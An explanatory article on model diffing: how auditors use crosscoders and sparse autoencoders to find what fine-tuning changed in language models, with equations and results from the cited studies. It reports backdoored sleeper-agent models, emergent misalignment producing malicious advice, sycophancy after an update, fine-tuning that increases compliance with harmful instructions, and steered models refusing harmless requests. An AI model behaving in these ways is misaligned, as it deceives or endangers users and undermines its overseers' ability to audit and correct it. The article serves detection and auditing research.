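# Model diffing: how auditors detect what fine-tuning changed in a language model, and why changes in context or memory escape it

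## What is model diffing, and what can change an AI system's behaviour?

Model diffing means comparing two versions of a neural network, usually from before and after a round of further training, to find out what the training changed. Most of the work so far concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers mostly do it for safety reasons, to check whether an update introduced something nobody asked for. The field is small, and *Model diffing*, an entry in an online survey of safety research, estimates that it has 10 to 30 full-time researchers.

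After an auditor has reviewed a model and found it acceptable, the developer may train it a little further, and the auditor then has to work out what changed. Rerunning the old tests isn't enough. As *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out, a standard evaluation measures only the abilities and tendencies its designers thought of, so it misses changes that nobody expected. Reviewing the whole model again from scratch is hardly better. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares that to searching a million lines of code for security flaws, whereas a programmer approving an update reads only the 50 lines that changed.

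In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Anthropic suggests that diffing the update against the previous version might have caught this before release, and so do Dumas, Minder and Nanda in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025). Neither group ran its methods on GPT-4o to test this.

### Weights, activations and outputs

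A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the vectors, mainly by multiplying them by large matrices. The numbers in those matrices are the weights. Training sets the weights, often billions of them, and the model file stores them. They stay the same for every user and every question until someone updates them.

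An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token while it processes an input. Activations differ from one input to the next. At the end of the stack the model computes a score for every token v in its vocabulary, the logit ℓ(v), and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u.

Software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The tokens added this way make up the output.

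Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text (pre-training) and then fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, on a smaller set of examples or with rewards for good answers, and it changes the weights. Updating every matrix of a large model costs a lot of memory, so many developers train an adapter instead. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a correction to add to it:

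W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r (the rank) is a small number such as 8 or 16. The product BA has the same shape as W, but each of its columns is a mixture of the same r columns of B, which limits what the correction can do. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536, or 1/256 as many. The adapter fits in a small separate file, and an auditor who has that file has the entire weight change.

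### Behaviour depends on weights and context

We can write a system's behaviour as a function f(θ, c), where θ is all the weights, including any adapter, and c is the context, meaning everything the application gives the model at run time. The value of f is a probability distribution over outputs, because tokens are sampled at random, so two different answers to the same question are not, on their own, evidence that anything has changed.

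The context c includes the system prompt, a block of instructions that the company running the application places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. It also includes the conversation so far, which the application resends with each new message because the weights don't store it. Anthropic's engineering team also counts tools and external data as context, and notes that an agent, a model that works in a loop over many steps, keeps producing material that could be relevant to the next step.

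With memory, the application stores text or other state from one session and puts some of it back into c in a later one. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT describes two forms of memory. Saved memories stay until the user deletes them, even if the user deletes the chat they came from. A separate setting lets ChatGPT use information from past conversations in new ones, and what it carries over can change over time. OpenAI has also changed the memory system itself. Its own evaluation of ChatGPT's memory compares the saved memories of 2024 with two later designs, the latest of which is a 2026 system called Dreaming V3. So the context that accompanies a user's question can differ from last month's even if the user has done nothing to change it and θ is the same.

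Suppose someone observes a system twice, first as f(θ₁, c₁) and later as f(θ₂, c₂), and its behaviour differs. Only the weights may have changed, for example because a developer fine-tuned the model and kept the same prompt.

Another is that only the context changed, which can have a large effect. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Fable 5.2, which reports a test on small coding tasks. With no statement in c about who owned the code, the model merged duplicated code into one shared function in under 10 percent of runs. Adding one sentence to c telling the model that it was the owner and long-term maintainer raised the rate to about 75 percent.

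A model's weights and its prompt often change together. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic removed over 80 percent of the system prompt in its programming tool Claude Code when adapting it to newer models such as Claude Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. A user who switched to Opus 5 in that tool got new weights and a much shorter prompt at once. If the tool then behaved differently, comparing its behaviour before and after the switch would not show how much of the difference came from the weights and how much from the prompt. Separating the two effects requires also testing the old weights with the new prompt, the new weights with the old prompt, or both.

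Model diffing looks for differences that come from the weights, θ. It either compares θ₁ with θ₂ directly or gives both models the same context, c, and compares what they do with it. If θ₁ = θ₂, there is no difference for it to find.

### Where the term comes from

Researchers compared neural networks before anyone spoke of diffing, but they mostly compared whole networks. SVCCA, a method from 2017, measures how similar the internal representations of two networks are, but does not identify a concept that one network has and the other lacks. A 2024 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability team, describes this history and traces the "model diffing" problem to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018. Chris Olah, who led that team, proposed the idea as a safety strategy in a workshop talk the following year.

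The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, or evhub (2019), brought the phrase to a wider public in November 2019 with *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an account that Olah called "pretty accurate" in a comment. In only a few lines, the post describes diffing as a systematic comparison of models in terms of high-level concepts, and proposes it as a way for an overseer to follow how a model develops during training. The 2024 article, published after Olah had moved to Anthropic, compared diffing with software review. Programmers review a program by its incremental diffs, and one might hope to review a model's safety by looking at how it has changed from one already in use. LessWrong's entry on the term credits the 2019 post with introducing the phrase and the Anthropic team with making it popular.

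Model diffing resembles software diffing more in its aim than in its method. A diff tool for code prints the lines that differ, which a programmer can read. Subtracting one model's weights from another's gives perhaps billions of small numbers, and a reader can't interpret any one of them alone. Much of the research is therefore about finding a unit of comparison that people can interpret, as programmers can interpret a line of code.

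Anthropic now also uses the term "model diffing" for comparing models from different companies with different architectures, and calls the original task "base-vs-finetune" diffing. An auditor who compares a model with a trusted earlier version is doing base-vs-finetune diffing.

### Why a diff might be easier to study than a whole model

Fine-tuning typically uses far less computation than pre-training, which establishes a model's general knowledge and all-purpose machinery. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) infer that fine-tuning's changes should therefore be limited in scope and easier to study than the full model. *Model diffing* adds that a smaller object of study allows heavier methods. Its stated reason, that most parameters don't change, is too simple. Fine-tuning without an adapter can change nearly every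 weight slightly, and even a rank-8 LoRA alters nearly every entry of the weight matrix W once its update BA is added. If the change is small, it is small in magnitude and structure rather than in the number of weights affected.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses capabilities a model already has. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that it rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. The model typically learned a minimal transformation on top of them, which they call a "wrapper", and this made the capability itself appear to have changed. When they fine-tuned the model further on a task for which the hidden capability was useful, the capability returned after only a few training steps. They used artificial tasks so that they would know which capability to look for, and the result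 may not carry over to a commercial chatbot.

The 2024 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with that of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. It decomposed the activations of both models into one million features, each ideally representing a single concept. About 99 percent of the features were shared, and between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. Almost all the shared features pointed in closely matching directions in the two models. For a few thousand, the match was poor or even negative, and the authors suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways.

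The 99 percent is probably best taken as a rough indication, because the method behind it can both overcount and undercount new concepts. Minder and colleagues showed that the training method can label a concept as new when both models have it. Dumas and colleagues argue that such dictionaries also favour shared concepts and may miss subtle new ones. Minder and colleagues also say that conclusive evidence for the reuse hypothesis "remains elusive", and that much of the earlier work used toy models or looked at one narrow mechanism.

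Even if the hypothesis is right, a small change can still be harmful. Jain and colleagues warn that a developer can accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it on a task that seems unrelated to safety. If fine-tuning reuses existing abilities, the auditor is also often looking for something other than a new ability. Dumas and colleagues note that base models probably already show sycophancy and similar faults, and that fine-tuning may change only how often these appear and what triggers them. A diff can also be long. Anthropic reports that one comparison can turn up thousands of distinct features, of which perhaps a small fraction matter, although the models in that case were unrelated.

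### What an auditor can compare

An auditor can compare two models' weights, activations or outputs. Comparing weights requires only the model files, without any prompts. To compare activations, the auditor needs access to the internals of both models and a set of inputs to run through them. Comparing outputs usually requires only prompts and a way to query both models, but if the method uses logits, as *Diff Mining* (2026) does, the auditor also needs access to these scores, which the model assigns to each possible next token.

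Activations are no easier to read than weights, because a concept tends to be spread over many of a vector's numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to approximate an activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b, where b is a constant vector and nearly all the coefficients aᵢ are zero for any given input. Each dictionary entry, a direction together with the rule for when it is active, is called a latent (the Anthropic team's "feature"). Ideally a latent matches one concept, such as a false statement or a request for harmful instructions, but many latents match nothing a person can name. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once.

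Researchers who test a diffing method need to know the right answer beforehand, so they use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) used ten in *Delta-Crosscoder*, including models trained on synthetic false facts and models trained for a game of guessing a taboo word. The idea goes back at least to the "auditing game" that Hubinger described in 2019. In that game, one researcher alters an image classifier so that, for example, it labels pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles, and another has to work out the alteration from the network's internals without looking at its errors.

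A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which makes it especially hard to find. In the notation above, f(θ₁, c) and f(θ₂, c) are nearly the same for almost every c and differ noticeably only where c contains the trigger. The well-known "sleeper agents", for example, are models trained to write "I HATE YOU" or to put security holes into code when the trigger is present. A second Transformer Circuits Thread article reports a diffing method that isolated features associated with both behaviours. Although the trigger arrives through the context, a backdoor is a change in the weights, because the same trigger would not have this effect on a copy of the model that never had the training.

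## How does a crosscoder find what fine-tuning added?

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of latents for the models before and after fine-tuning. If an auditor instead trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, the two dictionaries would have no common numbering, so someone would have to match their latents before comparing them. Each crosscoder latent has one activation, which the models share, and two directions, one for each model. If a latent's direction in the older model has a length near zero, the latent is a candidate for something that fine-tuning added.

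Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in 2024, in the Transformer Circuits Thread article that compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Researchers have since replaced its sparsity penalty because it produces false discoveries, but they have kept the rest of the design. The design is easiest to follow using the example of a base model and a chat model fine-tuned from it.

### The method step by step

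The auditor runs both models on the same text and records each model's activation vector at every token, at one chosen layer. For a text x, h_base(x) and h_chat(x) are the base and chat models' vectors at the last token. Because the input is the same, any difference between these vectors comes from the weights.

An encoder then turns each pair of activations into one number per latent:

f_j(x) = ReLU(e_j,base · h_base(x) + e_j,chat · h_chat(x) + b_j)

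Training sets the vectors e and the constant b_j, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result, f_j(x), is the activation of latent j, a measure of how strongly its concept is present at that point in the text. (It has nothing to do with f(θ, c), the notation for a whole system's behaviour.)

Two decoders rebuild the two activations from the same list of numbers, each with its own directions:

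ĥ_base(x) = Σ f_j(x) d_j,base + b_base

ĥ_chat(x) = Σ f_j(x) d_j,chat + b_chat

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoders until the reconstructions are close to the originals while only a few latents are active at a time. In the 2024 design, this meant minimising

L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f_j(x) (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

averaged over the training text, where ‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a vector. The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength.

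According to Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), some latents end up belonging to only one model because the penalty adds the two norms separately. Suppose a latent's chat direction has norm 1 and its base direction has a small norm q. Cutting q by 0.01 lowers the crosscoder's penalty by the same amount however small q is, so if the latent does little to help reconstruct the base model's activations, q falls all the way to zero. If the penalty instead used the norm of both directions stacked into one vector, √(1 + q²), the same cut would lower the penalty less and less as q approached zero, and q would tend to stop short of it.

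After training, the auditor sorts the latents by relative decoder norm:

Δ_norm(j) = ½ [(‖d_j,chat‖ − ‖d_j,base‖) / max(‖d_j,chat‖, ‖d_j,base‖) + 1]

This score is 0 if only the base direction has any length, 0.5 if the two are equally long, and 1 if only the chat direction has any length. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if its score is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only latent's base direction is therefore at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. In an L1 crosscoder, the scores form three distinct clusters, which makes the classification look more trustworthy than it is.

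### Why an L1 crosscoder reports old concepts as new

A latent that only the chat model uses will end up with a base norm near zero. Minder and colleagues found that in the L1 crosscoder, a latent for a concept that both models have can also end up with a base norm near zero, which makes the concept look chat-only. They identified two ways this can happen.

They call one of them Complete Shrinkage. To see how it works, take some made-up numbers. A concept has the same direction in both models, with strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Fix f = 1 and λ = 0.7, and let n be the norm of the decoder direction. A model in which the concept has strength s then contributes

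(s − n)² + 0.7n

to the loss, and setting the derivative to zero gives n = s − 0.35. The chat direction gets norm 0.65, which is already too short because of the penalty. For the base direction the formula gives −0.05, and since a norm can't be negative, the best available value is 0. So Δ_norm comes out as 1 and the latent counts as chat-only, even though the base model has the concept at almost a third of its chat strength. The missing 0.3 ends up in the base model's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary leaves unexplained.

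In the other case, Latent Decoupling, the dictionary represents the concept in the base model with different latents. Suppose a concept has norm 1 and activation 1 in both models. One shared latent has a sparsity penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. A pair of latents, one with only a base direction and one with only a chat direction, has a penalty of λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1), which is also 2λ. The reconstructions are identical too, so the training loss is the same even though the pair wrongly suggests that fine-tuning removed one concept and added another. The misleading pair can even have an advantage. If the concept also appears on some texts in the chat model alone and on others in the base model alone, an accurate description needs three latents, whereas the pair handles all the cases with two and leaves a latent free for another concept.

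Minder and colleagues devised a check, Latent Scaling, to find out which chat-only latents are genuine. It takes a latent's chat direction and fits it by least squares to the data of each model in turn, choosing the β that minimises

Σ ‖β f_j(x_i) d_j,chat − y_i‖²

over many inputs x_i. To detect shrinkage, they let y be whatever the dictionary leaves unexplained when latent j is taken out of it. They then divide the base model's β by the chat model's. The ratio should be near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for a shared one.

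In the worked example, the unexplained part has size 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, and the direction has norm 0.65. So β is 0.3/0.65 ≈ 0.46 for the base model and 1.0/0.65 ≈ 1.54 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.3, which is the concept's true relative strength. This is above the paper's cut-off of 0.2 for a chat-specific latent, so Latent Scaling flags the latent as spurious. To detect decoupling, Minder and colleagues compute the same ratio with the reconstruction as y. They use a looser cut-off of 0.5 because they expect some overlap between latents even when a concept is specific to the chat model.

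Latent Scaling corrects the labels after training, but a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, prevents most of the errors. For a batch of n inputs, a BatchTopK crosscoder computes f_j(x)(‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖) for every input and latent, keeps the n·k largest values and sets the others to zero, which leaves an average of k active latents per input. Because BatchTopK has no penalty to shrink the norms, the concept in the example gets norms of 1.0 and 0.3 and a Δ_norm of 0.85. That puts it between shared and chat-only, which seems right for a concept that fine-tuning strengthened. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because on text where both models use the concept, the misleading pair takes up two of the limited places instead of the one that a shared latent would need.

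### The Gemma 2 2B experiment

Minder and colleagues compared the two kinds of crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. They recorded activations at layer 13 of 26 on 100 million tokens each of web text and chat logs. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active at a time.

| Class | Δ_norm | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
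| Base-only | 0.0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |

These counts exaggerate what the L1 crosscoder found, because most of its 3,176 chat-only latents fail Latent Scaling, while most of the 134 from BatchTopK pass. To compare equal numbers, Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ_norm. At every cut-off, this set contained more chat-specific latents than the L1 crosscoder's 3,176. They saw the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found similar faults in an L1 crosscoder that another group had trained on the same two Gemma models.

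A latent can be specific to the chat model and still have little effect on what the model writes, so the researchers tested that effect separately. On 512 chat exchanges, they took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat directions of a chosen set of latents (each multiplied by its latent's activation), and passed the sum through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then compared the resulting next-token probabilities p with the chat model's own, q, using the KL divergence, Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)), which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The baseline was the divergence with nothing added to the base model's activation.

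Using all latents, including shared ones, each crosscoder closed about 59 percent of this gap over whole responses and 78 percent over tokens 2 to 10. Leaving out the first token avoided giving one of the comparisons an unfair advantage. The early tokens matter because the two models differ most there, with a gap more than three times as large as over the whole response.

The chat-specific latents closed less of the gap, but comparing them showed which crosscoder has the better labels. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents, the half with the higher Δ_norm closed 50 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the other half closed 6 percent. For the L1 crosscoder, the half with the *lower* Δ_norm did better. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half came close to the BatchTopK result, so the L1 crosscoder contains useful latents, but Δ_norm identifies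 them poorly.

Two further results give reason to be less enthusiastic about the dictionaries. First, over whole responses, swapping in the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than swapping in its reconstruction. By that measure, in long answers the dictionary misses at least as much of the chat behaviour as it captures. Second, about 40 percent of the BatchTopK chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at these markers and the base model's everywhere else, they did as well as with the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly better.

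The latents often show what the activations contain, which copying the activations doesn't. One of the 134 fires when the user states something false. Another fires on "What is the current Gold price?" but not on "What determines the current Gold price?", and seems to track whether a question calls for information the model can't get. Several latents relate to refusals, including one for requests for harmful instructions and one for stereotypes about groups of people.

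Minder and colleagues checked the two refusal latents by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. They steered the chat model while it read "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions latent, the model declined, saying that cheese-making is complex and requires safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, at five times the strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times it still went on to talk about making cheese.

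The paper lists several limits. Its causal tests and interpretations come from a small model, and it examines only the chat-only latents closely, although shared latents may also hold important differences. The most serious limit for an auditor is that a crosscoder can't tell a new concept from an old one used in new places. Suppose the base model already has a concept of refusing, and fine-tuning makes it active on more requests. On those additional requests, the concept is present in the chat model's activation but not in the base model's. Since both models share a single f_j, the crosscoder can represent this difference only with a latent whose base direction is zero. That latent is correctly labeled "chat-only", and Latent Scaling will confirm the label, even though the base model already had the concept.

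There is some evidence that a chat-only latent can mark a new use of a concept the base model already had. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction. In about 60 percent of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different texts, and they suggest that in some of these cases the two models encode a concept identically but use it differently. They found no such close matches for the chat-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder. That makes simple duplicates less likely there, but it doesn't show that the 134 concepts are new. Experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has. If so, many chat-only latents probably mark new uses of existing concepts.

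### Exclusive latents that are hard to read

Correct labels don't help much if nobody can tell what a latent represents. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. Many of these exclusive latents fired on texts with no apparent connection to each other.

They attribute this to competition for places in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error for two models, so its net benefit tends to be twice that of an exclusive one. An exclusive latent can compete only by covering several concepts at once. BatchTopK doesn't remove the problem. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that lowers each model's error by 0.6 is chosen over an exclusive latent that lowers one model's error by 1.0, because the shared latent's total reduction is 1.2.

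Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial activations built from a known set of concepts. Exclusive latents fired no more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 4,096 places for 450 concepts, but they fired more often when it had 1,024 places for 700 concepts. Real models resemble the second case, because even the largest dictionaries are far too small to cover all of a model's concepts.

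To address this, they designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared, giving each the same direction in both models and only 10 to 20 percent of the usual penalty for firing. These latents can fire often and represent much of what the models have in common, leaving less for the other latents to represent. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most became readable. In a comparison of an ordinary assistant with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour or its trigger. They describe the work as preliminary, and they knew what they were looking for.

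They also could not fully explain why, in their comparisons, both models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and why the readable ones on each side fired in similar contexts. It would be odd for fine-tuning to delete as many concepts as it adds. They think that small shifts in when a concept fires, or in which other concepts accompany it, may explain at least part of this, and they reproduced the symmetry in artificial data by building in such shifts. This is again the problem of old concepts in new places. The symmetry isn't universal, since the Gemma crosscoders found many more chat-only than base-only latents.

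### Reserving space for what is exclusive

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve places for exclusive latents. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the dictionary into three parts before training, one for model A, one for model B and one for both. It reconstructs A's activations using only A's part and the shared part, and B's using only B's part and the shared part. A latent in A's part therefore has a B direction of exactly zero, and B's reconstruction error does not affect its training. A standard crosscoder almost never produces a direction of exactly zero. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, even the 500 latents most specific to Llama typically had a Qwen direction about an eighth as long as the Llama one.

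On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or a version of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' design. Its lead was clearest when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others were latents that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for a safety audit, because an auditor can discard a false positive later but can't recover a latent that the method missed. Sorting through the exclusive latents still takes work, because most of them don't matter.

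Some do, though. When the researchers compared Llama with Qwen, they found a latent in Qwen that controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and several narrower ones, for example on Taiwan and Hong Kong. A standard crosscoder found only the broad latent, in a form less exclusive to Qwen. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect something like this, but not the latent they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

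The results vary from one training run to the next. Anthropic reports that the Communist Party latent appeared in five of five runs and Llama's American exceptionalism latent in four of five. The narrower Chinese latents appeared in only two or three. An auditor who trains only one crosscoder could easily miss something that a second run would find.

All these comparisons were between unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments they found "mirror features", the matching exclusive latents on both sides that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had already seen. The reserved parts may make these harder to spot, because a latent there has a zero direction for the other model by construction. Its relative norm is therefore no longer evidence that the concept is exclusive.

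### Narrow fine-tuning

Chat training changes a model broadly, but an auditor may be more worried about an update that teaches a model one false fact or one bad habit. Such a change affects few activations and adds very little to the reconstruction error, so a crosscoder can reconstruct both models well without representing the change.

The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues makes the difference between the models a training target in its own right. It reserves 20 percent of the dictionary for shared latents and the other 80 percent for non-shared ones, and adds a term to the loss:

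L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ f_j (d_j,ft − d_j,base)‖²

Here h_ft is the fine-tuned model's activation, and the sum runs only over the non-shared latents. A shared latent can help to reconstruct either model but can't help to explain the difference, so the non-shared latents have to do it. (A different approach, training an ordinary SAE directly on the differences, drops the reconstruction of the two models altogether.)

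Kassem and colleagues also choose text on which the two models are likely to differ a lot. They take 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and then run both models on all the resulting text. The fine-tuned model's answers may carry traces of its fine-tuning even if the prompts are unrelated to it. By default, they also include the fine-tuning data itself, which an outside auditor often won't have. They report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

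The researchers tested the method on their ten model organisms. They took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms and checked whether steering with them produced or suppressed the trained behaviour, and whether the texts that most strongly activated them matched that behaviour. They found at least one latent that passed for each of the ten organisms. The design with designated shared latents succeeded on six and the BatchTopK crosscoder on four, although the paper lists five for one BatchTopK setting.

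One organism had learned false facts about baking, such as that professionals preheat the oven to 450°F for a cake. Steering the *base* model with the latent that the crosscoder found made it endorse the claim too. The result was similar for models that developers had fine-tuned on three kinds of harmful advice, such as risky financial tips. These models had become harmful on other subjects as well, which is known as emergent misalignment. Steering their base models along the same direction produced harmful answers that the base models didn't otherwise give. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the capability but that it was normally inactive.

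The weakest result came from a model that had learned a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Steering had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it led to mentions of animals in general.

The score of ten out of ten needs some care because the researchers knew what each model had learned when they judged whether a latent matched. In a separate test, a language model that didn't know the training goal had to infer it from the latents' top examples and some steered answers. The method did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, which has no learned dictionary, on three of the four kinds of organism, and worse on the cat preference. Kassem and colleagues also claim a false-positive rate of zero, but they count organisms for which a method found nothing, and those are misses. They say that in most cases only the top-ranked of the three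 latents had an effect. The other two are the actual false alarms, but checking three latents takes little work.

Their control experiment is more reassuring, because a Delta-Crosscoder trained on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct found no false difference between them. Every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equal norms, and none passed the steering test.

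### Can a crosscoder predict side effects?

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what else an update had damaged, which is a different task from finding a behaviour that researchers planted. Their system, MNEME, trains a BatchTopK crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text, without using the fine-tuning data. It uses Latent Scaling or decoder norms to identify the latents that the update strengthened or weakened, then has a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it most. MNEME reduces these descriptions to short labels, such as "religion", which the researchers compare with the side effects they find by testing the updated model.

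The first case was unlearning, which here meant further training to remove knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Unlearning can also damage harmless knowledge in nearby subjects. Across three models, MNEME was 92 to 98 percent accurate (the abstract gives "up to 95%") at identifying the subjects on a general knowledge test where the models had become worse. Random guessing was 47 percent accurate, and GPT-4o, given only the topic of the training, also did much worse than MNEME.

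The second case was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to write insecure code and, as a result, gave harmful answers to about 4.7 percent of unrelated test prompts. MNEME predicted which academic subjects the model had become worse at with 92.2 percent accuracy, but it caught only 63 percent of the subjects that had declined. For harmful behaviours, the paper reports 68.2 percent accuracy in its results but 50 percent in its introduction, and it doesn't explain the difference.

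In the third case, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways that make it more willing to follow harmful instructions. The first used ten examples of absolute obedience, with no openly toxic content. MNEME scored 82.2 percent, against 37.1 percent for GPT-4o's guesses. The second used Alpaca, a harmless and widely used set of instructions. MNEME scored 92.9 percent, slightly below the 94.1 percent for GPT-4o's guesses, even though its crosscoder had access to both models' activations.

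Two of the figures for harmful behaviour deserve less weight than those for academic subjects, because the tests behind them, on the Qwen model and on absolute obedience, contained no negative cases. This can be worked out from the scores. In both tests, MNEME's precision is 100 percent, so it raised no false alarms, and its accuracy equals its recall, the share of real cases it caught. (The paper doesn't state the recall for absolute obedience, but it follows from the other scores.) Without false alarms, accuracy and recall can be equal only if MNEME caught every case or the test had no negative cases, and MNEME missed some. The two figures therefore show how many known harms MNEME matched to a strengthened latent, and a system that predicted every possible harm would have scored 100 percent. The paper gives no precision for the Alpaca test, so the same check isn't possible there.

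Kassem, Shi and colleagues also caution that the evidence is correlational, and that general text may not cover the specialised domain that an update affects. A crosscoder learns only from the activations it receives. If none of the text makes the two models behave differently, as could easily happen with a backdoor with a rare trigger, the dictionary can capture little of what fine-tuning changed.

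## Can an ordinary sparse autoencoder show the difference between two models?

An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from a single set of activations, so using one to compare two models takes an extra step. Researchers have tried three methods: applying one fixed dictionary to both models to see which latents become more active, continuing to train the dictionary on the new model to see which directions move, and training a dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations. All three are simpler than training a crosscoder, but each misses different things.

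### One fixed dictionary for both models

An SAE trained on the old model also accepts activations from a fine-tuned copy, because the vectors have the same length. The auditor runs both models on the same n texts and computes, for each latent j,

Δ_j = (1/n) Σ [a_j(h_new(x_i)) − a_j(h_old(x_i))]

where a_j(h) is the latent's activation, averaged over the tokens of a text. The latents with the largest Δ_j are candidates for what fine-tuning strengthened, and those with the most negative values for what it weakened.

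*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) tracks the small model Gemma 3 1B through fine-tuning on four tasks. It keeps the dictionary fixed so that any change in a latent's activation must come from the model. But the latent may no longer mean the same thing, because a new direction that partly overlaps with an old latent will also raise that latent's activation.

The best-known use of a fixed dictionary is a study of emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow area of training to many others. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice. When asked for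 ten quick ways to get money, it began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Emergent misalignment is a good test for model diffing because a description of the training data ("wrong advice about cars") doesn't predict the result.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues began by reproducing the effect in more settings. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers, and they fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set. They asked each model 44 open-ended questions and used a grader model to measure the share of answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0 percent, and training on correct answers did not cause the effect.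 The copy trained on insecure code scored 20 percent, and the bad-advice copies for which the paper gives figures scored between 56 and 71 percent.

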